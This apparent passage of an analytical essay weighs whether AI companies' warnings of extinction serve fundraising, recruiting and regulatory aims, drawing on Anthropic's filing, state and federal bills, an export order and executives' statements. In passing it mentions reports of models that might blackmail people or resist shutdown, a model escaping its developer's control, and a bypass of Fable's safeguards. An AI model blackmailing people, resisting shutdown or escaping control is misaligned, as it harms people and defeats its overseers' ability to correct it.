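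Whether a warning still pays depends on the balance between these effects. Suppose that a warning, like the speech in the earlier example, raises the investor's estimate of the chance of AGI from 10% to 15%. But the investor now also thinks that in one out of ten cases where the company builds AGI, a disaster or a ban would leave the shareholders with nothing. The expected value is

0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 1,775,

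which is still well above the original 1,450. The warning would lose the company money only if the investor thought that AGI would end this badly in more than about 32% of cases. So it's possible for fear to raise money, but only if investors come away more impressed by AI's power than worried about losing everything.

A company can improve that balance by presenting itself as the careful one. Ng also includes this in his list, saying that fear lets a company "play savior" by claiming that its own AI will be safe, unlike its competitors'. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that AI would turn out very differently if people were "obsessed with safety", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). This fits Ng's description, but someone who was sincerely worried would also say it.

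The S-1 fits the critics' account less well. It was Anthropic's best opportunity to use fear to impress investors, but the company mostly tried to reassure them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of risks, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot", apparently to sound like a normal company. The Register's report on the filing did lead with models that might blackmail people or resist shutdown. Critics could also reply that lawyers keep such documents dull and that investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere.

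### Staff and standing

Fear was part of OpenAI's appeal long before it had a product. Citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Seymour writes that early backers such as Elon Musk repeatedly raised the threat of extinction, which Musk thought worse than climate change. According to Seymour, such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The reasoning was that if conscientious people didn't build AI, worse people would.

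That is an effective way to recruit people who are worried about AI, because it turns their worry into a reason to take the job. Skilled researchers can choose among many employers, and Bender and Hanna note that 24 left Google for AI start-ups in 2022. But the same worry can make people leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over it. Evan Hubinger stayed, but he publicly supported Coxon's warning and put the chance of extinction in the next ten years above 10%. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers such warnings attract and how many they drive away.

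Warnings also bring publicity. Karl Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* describes a week when news services reported that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. The company's blog post had said only that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, and that a slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers caught up. Bode calls the coverage "a lot of free marketing" for a company that wants people to think its software is extremely capable and ethically developed.

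His example is good, but it supports a slightly different conclusion. If the post was as mild as he says, journalists produced much of the drama. Anthropic may have benefited from the drama, and may even have expected it, but the headlines don't show what the company intended.

### Whether a motive is enough

People can have a motive to say something without saying it for that reason. A doctor who earns money from operations has a motive to recommend them, but many of her patients will need one anyway. Ng lists the incentives to spread fear about AI, but he thinks it is hard to guess why any particular person does something, and prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

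Companies also pass up chances for this kind of publicity. Bender and Hanna argue that claims about conscious machines are "a tactic to sell you on AI". But when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient, Google denied it and later fired him for leaking confidential information. Bender and Hanna could answer that a Google vice president then wrote that the model did "understand" concepts, so the company's message was at best mixed.

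The critics disagree about whether the people involved are sincere. Stephen Diehl begins *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* by saying that the industry leaders who talk about AGI are not. He compares them to professional wrestlers, who present staged fights as real (wrestlers call this "kayfabe"). He later calls the system "less a conscious deception" than a self-sustaining framework, and allows that some participants believe all of it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith. Bender and Hanna write that some investors are "true believers" in AGI.

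Critics can accept these points and still argue that the need to raise money shapes what the public hears about AI, even if nobody exaggerates to raise it. For example, ten founders might all say exactly what they think. Two think AI will transform or destroy the world, and eight think it will be a useful kind of software. If investors prefer the two with the grander views, then a few years later those two will be running the largest companies and giving most of the interviews. The public will mostly hear their views, even though all ten founders have been honest.

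Ng says he has seen people give mild warnings, enjoy the attention and gradually become more alarmist, then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they had said. This is only an anecdote, but most people will have noticed something similar in politics or at work.

Personal greed is a weaker explanation at Anthropic than it might seem. The seven co-founders say they plan to give away 80% of their shares in the company, a stake worth $112 billion at the IPO price. They would still keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Even if they wanted no money for themselves, they might want the company to have enough to beat its competitors.

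### The critics' own incentives

Critics of AI also have incentives that could be a reason to distrust them. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell. Zeteo offered its paying subscribers Marx's essay paired with one by Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real, so the publication could profit from both opinions. Diehl admits that critics and the media benefit from arguments about AGI. Ng says he strongly supports open-source AI, and some of the laws that frightened politicians might pass would hurt its developers.

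Critics can answer that the sums are not comparable, since no book about AI will earn anything like $81 billion. But a modest book deal may matter more to an academic than another billion does to a founder. A better answer is that people have more reason to worry about a speaker's incentives when they can't check the claim, and outsiders can check most of what the critics say, while only the companies know what their unreleased models can do.

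An argument isn't wrong just because its author profits from it. This applies to Amodei, who benefits from share sales, as much as to Bender and Hanna, who benefit from book sales. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), published a day after Seymour's article, Leigh Phillips argues that the Left shouldn't dismiss the dangers of AI as hype.

### Which claim the argument would establish

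If its premises were all true, the argument would establish the effect claim, at least for money, staff and standing, but not every harmful effect that critics have in mind. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. That might also be true, but a warning could raise money without distracting people, and the reverse is also possible.

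The argument would give the intent claim some support by showing that the companies have a motive. It could not show whether they act on that motive or whether they believe what they say. It gives the exaggeration claim even less support, because a true statement about AI's power would attract investors at least as well as a false one. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed, but the story could still be true even if it came from the industry.

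## The argument that talk of extinction steers regulation

Critics describe two ways that warnings of extinction might also benefit AI companies politically. The distraction argument is that the warnings draw lawmakers' attention away from copyright, transparency, labour and market power. The barrier argument is that they lead to safety rules only large companies can afford.

Both are versions of the effect claim, but they describe different effects on regulation. In the first, AI companies benefit because nobody regulates what they do today. In the second, large companies benefit from heavy regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. For example, a safety audit priced at $5 million a year would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its yearly revenue, but it would cost a start-up that earns $10 million half of its revenue.

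Both arguments could be true, since lawmakers could neglect present harms and also pass expensive safety rules. But critics who switch between them would reach the same verdict whatever a company did. If it supports a safety law, they say it is building a barrier to competitors, and if it opposes the law, they say its warnings were a distraction.

### The case that warnings distract

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna list harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, and accuse company laboratories of directing regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They describe the voluntary commitments AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 as "toothless" and as hinting at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real problems.

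Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a more historical version of the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that follows automated decision-making. He begins with a meeting of executives from several American tobacco companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, held because scientists had found evidence that smoking was harmful. The executives decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries copied them. Meta and YouTube used the same defence in a lawsuit in early 2026, when their experts argued that the evidence of addictive design was too weak.

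Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have done something new by shifting attention to what their products might do one day. Even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them observed. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril adds that Musk had used the same tactic in 2013, when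 he promoted his hyperloop to stop a high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting to agree on the strategy.

The best reply to this argument draws on Kayser-Bril's own comparison with cigarettes. Tobacco companies played down the danger because admitting it would have brought lawsuits and regulation, and an AI executive who cared only about profit would have the same reason to keep quiet. If an industry instead announces that its product might kill everybody, either it is using a very unusual strategy or some of its leaders believe what they are saying. The comparison makes such a strategy look unlikely from the start, so the claim that the warnings are strategic needs better evidence than their timing.

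The timing also has other explanations. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 documents and von der Leyen's speech, which gave officials a new reason to think about powerful AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the May statement too, and politicians may have been listening to them rather than to the executives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the call for a pause, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Musk had signed it, so he is easier to criticise for this. Von der Leyen might have wanted a weaker AI Act anyway, for example because she feared that European companies would fall behind.

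This reply works well against the idea of a deliberate strategy but less well against the distraction argument itself, because a sincere warning can draw attention away from other subjects just as easily as a cynical one.

### Which policies the industry should prefer

The forum post *AGI Hype* tries to work out the industry's incentives with a table. The table covers whether AGI arrives and whether policies target AGI or "narrow" AI (tools for well-defined tasks).

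| | Policies target narrow AI | Policies target AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | The rules don't fit the new technology and society is caught by surprise. For the industry: unclear | The rules may help, depending on the pace and scale of change. For the industry: unclear |
| AGI doesn't arrive | The rules shape how people use AI and may limit the industry's power. For the industry: negative | Companies profit from ordinary AI with few restrictions. For the industry: positive |

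The post concludes that policies focused on AGI are the industry's best bet. They clearly are in the bottom row. For the top row, the post argues that policy would matter less because AGI would probably make present business models obsolete.

That conclusion depends on the two cells marked "unclear". Say that without AGI, a company loses 10 under narrow policies and gains 10 under AGI policies. Call its payoffs if AGI arrives *a* under narrow policies and *b* under AGI policies, and let *p* be the chance of AGI. The company should prefer narrow policies whenever

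*p* × (*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*) × 20.

If policy makes no difference once AGI arrives, then *a* = *b*, the left side is zero and the post is right. But a company that built AGI might make far more money if no law dealt with AGI than if it needed a licence or had to stop for tests. The table below uses invented payoffs and a 30% chance of AGI.

| If AGI arrives | *a* | *b* | Expected payoff, narrow policies | Expected payoff, AGI policies |
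|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy makes no difference | 20 | 20 | −1 | 13 |
| AGI rules restrict whoever builds it | 100 | 20 | 23 | 13 |
| AGI rules keep out rivals | 100 | 150 | 23 | 52 |
| AGI without rules ends in disaster | −100 | 20 | −37 | 13 |

In the second row, the company does better if lawmakers spend their time on copyright and leave AGI alone. With those payoffs, this is true whenever the chance of AGI is above 20%, and executives who say that AGI is a few years away presumably put it higher than that. The third row is the barrier argument, which can support the post's conclusion. The conclusion also holds in the fourth row, but there the company wants rules on AGI for the same reason as everybody else.

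The bottom row of the table is also open to some doubt. A legislature can regulate both kinds of AI, and an audit designed with AGI in mind costs money even if AGI never arrives. *AGI Hype* acknowledges that fear often increases support for strict rules, but expects governments to put safety second because they see AGI as an asset in an arms race. It also says that nobody can present evidence about the executives' intentions. One reader replied that choosing policies on the assumption that AGI is very unlikely would be a serious mistake if it were near. The author answered that lawmakers should weigh research from the whole field and not take the industry's word for it, which is sensible whichever row applies.

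### Whether warnings crowd out other concerns

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument on the public. It reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from an online panel, balanced by sex and ideology. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

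The headlines about extinction made people take that risk more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
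|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

*P* is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

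Only one of the seven effects is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so it should not be dismissed, but the effect did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction effect is likely to be small, at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. But lawmakers differ from survey respondents, who can rate both dangers highly, because a committee with time for only one bill has to choose. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

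In 2023, when warnings of extinction first spread widely, American policymakers still addressed other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and liability for content. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. But an international meeting has some reason to focus on global dangers.

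Groups that work on present harms did not lose their funding either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million. Well-known critics of present harms also seem to have gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings of spring 2023 than before.

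Evidence from Google searches is more mixed. In a simple statistical model of searches since the start of 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount, and most other topics hardly moved. The fall for copyright is consistent with the claim that warnings about extinction push such subjects aside. However, searches for copyright were higher after the spring of 2023 than before it, and the model could easily have missed other causes.

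People sometimes also point to environmentalism, where few complain that talk of climate catastrophe distracts from overfishing. That may only be because few environmentalists care about overfishing but not the climate. The evidence on grants, followers and searches has a different weakness, which is that ChatGPT had made almost everything to do with AI more popular, so all three could have grown even if warnings were holding them back.

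The strongest evidence for the distraction argument comes from Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft law that combined safety audits for the most advanced models with a three-year block on some state AI laws. The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks, according to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call (2026). Authors who suspect that a company trained its model on their books could use such summaries to investigate. Worker and consumer advocates objected to losing state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). In July, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good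 because it would override so many state laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

Here a safety law would have come at the expense of transparency. The sponsors listed the laws they meant to override, so "trade" describes this better than "distraction". Congress had earlier considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Without the warnings about extinction, companies might have got a similar block and given up nothing in return. The draft also left in place state laws on how people use AI, which cover many of the harms that Bender and Hanna list.

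### What the companies did about safety laws

The barrier argument has had powerful supporters. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. If large companies wanted safety rules as a barrier, they should have welcomed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most advanced models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill included a "kill switch" requirement.

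In a long post on 7 December 2026, Amodei recalled that all the big companies hated the bill far more than they usually hate legislation. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Amodei believed that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. The report says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. The governor vetoed the bill anyway.

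Amodei is not a neutral witness, and some readers took his post as a confession. One asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and concluded that he wanted to control who could build AI. Others said his real aim was to suppress open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's. His account still counts against the barrier argument as a theory of the whole industry. Supporters of the argument could answer that the companies want a barrier, but not this one. They may be right, but they should then say in advance which rules the companies would support.

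The argument fits Anthropic better. After California passed a milder law, SB 53, the company pushed for stronger ones in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes it played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules. But Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates who want lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). This suggests that the industry's richest backers don't believe safety rules protect large AI companies. The Illinois law is also a poor barrier against start-ups, because the audits it requires are for large developers, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

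In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

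Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's bill. The main bill before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's version was much weaker. Both bills required outside evaluators to examine the companies' models, but Anthropic's let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing in the bill required it to consider the harm of not blocking one. Hashim thought Anthropic's bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security.

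Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals written as legislation. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic hoped to see in law, and that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for. In December, Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law.

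The leaked draft is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it is bad evidence for the barrier argument. Cheap audits by self-certified evaluators wouldn't keep a small rival out of the market, and a government that can rarely block any model can't easily block an open-source one. The draft looks more like what a company would write if it wanted light and predictable rules. It doesn't fit the distraction argument well either, since it left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

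### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear the government. On 10 June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models. Two days later, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026), it switched both models off for everyone.

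Some observers thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. It had first presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." A Financial Times analysis, summarised in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. The digital rights group EFF opposed the order but agreed that Anthropic had contributed to the anxieties behind it.

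It is hard to say how much the warnings mattered. Anthropic understood that officials had acted because they learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It called the flaw narrow and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone, could be made to do similar things. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks replied that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, even though Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The government had also been feuding with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials published neither the order nor their reasons. Anthropic had both warned more than OpenAI and had a worse relationship with the administration, so we can't tell from comparing the two companies which difference mattered.

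The export order immediately hurt Anthropic, which lost its best products and gave business customers a reason to avoid relying on it. As one person told Axios, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off" (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). The lasting damage seems smaller, since the Commerce Department withdrew the controls within three weeks and the company's valuation rose from $965 billion before the order to $1.5 trillion at its share sale in November.

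A week before that sale, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the complaint relies partly on the companies' own statements that AI could one day destroy humanity. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk, who runs SpaceX, spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

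The case rests on California's law against unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that developing AGI is itself unlawful, an ambitious theory that no court has ruled on. Even if it fails, the companies will have to pay lawyers to argue that a judge should not act on their own executives' warnings. The tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel took care never to give their opponents such warnings to use against them.

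## Testing whether the companies mean what they say

The intent claim combines two accusations: that AI executives don't believe their own warnings, and that they issue them to sell something. We can't directly observe what the executives believe, but someone pretending to be afraid will probably behave differently from someone who is afraid, and there is now a long record of how these executives have behaved.

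| Evidence | If the fear is a sales pitch | If the fear is real |
|---|---|---|
| When the worry began | Once there was something to sell | Before there was anything to sell |
| Which executives express it | Those who gain most from excitement about AI | Those who already held the view, whatever their company sells |
| When they express it | Mostly while raising money | At any time |
| What they say in private | Less alarming than their public warnings | At least as alarming |
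| What they tell investors under legal liability | Milder than their public warnings | As strong as their public warnings |
| What they give up | Little or nothing | Money, jobs or control |

None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the same point in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI is dangerous.

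### A worry older than the companies

The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control eventually. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Defenders of the companies sometimes date the institute to 2010, which would make it no older than DeepMind, the oldest of the leading AGI companies. The institute first aimed to build advanced AI quickly, but within a few years Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers. Ball also mentions Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published a year before OpenAI started.

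So the companies did not invent the fear, and some of their founders went ahead despite it. According to their supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models.

A company can still exploit a fear that it didn't invent. Ball thinks the technology industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". This is a serious criticism of the industry, but it doesn't accuse the leaders of lying, because it suggests they believe what they say.

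Statements that founders made before they had a company to promote are more useful. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was founded ten months later. The post is good evidence that he took the danger seriously in 2015, though it can't show what he thinks now.

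### Which executives warn

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the risk of extinction from AI. If warning about that risk helped sell AI, we would expect them to do it, since they have the most AI to sell.

| Executive | Occasion | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Interview, 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Public remarks, 2018 | An AI overlord was not something to worry about |
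| Sundar Pichai, Google | *60 Minutes*, 2023 | Humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | WIRED, 2023 | He was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The New Yorker, 2023 | AI was no different from a microwave oven, and he had never worried about it |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Letter to shareholders, 2024 | The benefits would be astounding (he did not mention extinction) |

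Huang is the most awkward case for the critics because he had as much to gain as anyone from making AI sound overwhelmingly powerful, yet he compared it to a kitchen appliance. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that run large AI models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

The critics might say that these companies sell different things. Nvidia gets its orders whether or not Huang frightens anyone, and Microsoft sells office software to cautious businesses. A young company that needs outside investors and has to stand out from its rivals could gain much more from fear. That is a reasonable answer, but it limits the accusation to a few laboratories instead of the whole industry. It also doesn't explain why Demis Hassabis, who already had Google's funding, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

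A better test is to follow one person through several jobs. Lists of AI companies that keep quiet about extinction sometimes include xAI, along with Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. That may be fair to xAI's official statements, but its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI since at least 2014, when he had no AI company of his own. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that he and Altman have both backed a call by Amodei for companies to slow the development of more powerful models. Musk's view seems to have stayed the same as his business interests changed. However, he signed the March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause in the same month that he incorporated xAI, which would have benefited from a pause at OpenAI. He may well be afraid of AI and also choose to say so when it suits him.

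The executives who used to dismiss the subject have also moved a little. In October 2026, Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. This position is far from both predicting extinction and being "not at all worried".

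### How Altman and Amodei changed their tone

Altman's statements have changed with his circumstances. In June 2015, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Soares and Yudkowsky complain in their supplement that when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but not the threat he had described in 2015. He did tell the senators that the technology could "go quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

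By November 2023, Sam Altman was saying that he didn't think everybody would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best time ever. In September 2024, he published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which the only specific drawback of AI he mentioned was disruption to jobs. Nine days later, OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round.

This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman uses fear to raise money. His tone grew more cheerful as the sums grew larger, and he left extinction out of his prepared list when he spoke to the Senate, where a frightening speech might have done most to shape the rules. The record fits rather well with a different cynical theory, that he is an opportunist who changes his tone to suit the people he needs. In 2015 he needed Musk's money and researchers who worried about AI, so fear was useful. By 2024 he needed ordinary investors, who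 presumably prefer good news.

An honest man would do the same if seeing the models he was building had reassured him, or if his lawyers had told him to be careful. Public statements alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

In September 2026, Altman again sounded more worried. The National reports that he ruled out selling shares to the public that year and cited safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Delaying a share sale for safety would be a real sacrifice for a company that spends as much as OpenAI. But by December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected. If Altman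 already suspected in September that demand was weak, citing safety would have been less embarrassing than saying so.

Amodei is probably the more important case, since Anthropic is the company that critics most often accuse of selling fear. In October 2024, while Anthropic was seeking investment, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a roughly 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be. He suggested that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He wrote it partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". If he believed that fear attracted investors, he probably would not have tried to shed that reputation at that time.

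The essay is evidence against the claim that companies use fear to sell AI, but not against the claim that they use hype. A promise to cure most diseases within a decade raises expectations at least as much as a warning of extinction. The timing also looks different for another essay. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is mostly about dangers, in January 2026, and Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round the next month. But if a company raises money every few months, anything its chief executive writes will appear close to a funding round. A proper test would have people rate how alarming each of Amodei's interviews and essays was, without knowing the dates, and check whether the ratings rose before funding rounds. Nobody seems to have done this.

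### What people say in private

If the warnings are marketing, the people who give them should sound less worried in private than in public. Jacob Coxon claims the reverse. In one of his resignation posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. This evidence bears directly on the question, but it comes from one person, he didn't name the executives, and outsiders can't check it.

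Documents are a better test. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails that the founders never meant to publish. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. This matches what he was writing on his blog. But the private email was also a sales pitch, since Altman was proposing a new laboratory to a rich man who was known to fear AI.

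In a September 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, told Musk that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" and did not want to give him enough control to create one. Musk was their most important donor, and he replied by threatening to stop funding them. The email is stronger evidence of sincerity, because people who were only pretending to worry about AGI would probably not have risked annoying him. But they were also fighting over who would run the company, and the two founders may have found it more comfortable to cite the danger of a dictatorship than their own interest in control.

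Some evidence also exists of what executives who dismiss the danger say in private. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. Zuckerberg evidently thought that talk of catastrophe was bad for business. Google's co-founder Larry Page, who said almost nothing in public, reportedly went further and dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" because he saw superintelligent machines as the next step in evolution.

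Surveys could show whether AI companies' staff believe what the companies say. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the employees who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly about its future. The result suggests that Anthropic's staff believe its promises of enormous advances. It doesn't show whether they believe its warnings, because a person can expect a Nobel-level discovery without expecting any danger.

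The survey isn't quite private either, since Anthropic ran it and published the result ten days before filing to sell shares. The employees who didn't respond may be less excited, and those who did probably own shares. Even so, 91% is so high that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, so the staff's views can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what will happen.

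### What Anthropic told its investors

American law lets buyers of shares sue over false statements and misleading omissions in a prospectus, so exaggerating there is riskier than exaggerating in an interview, which may only embarrass the executive. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September 2026 that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss until its directors had to sign a document about it.

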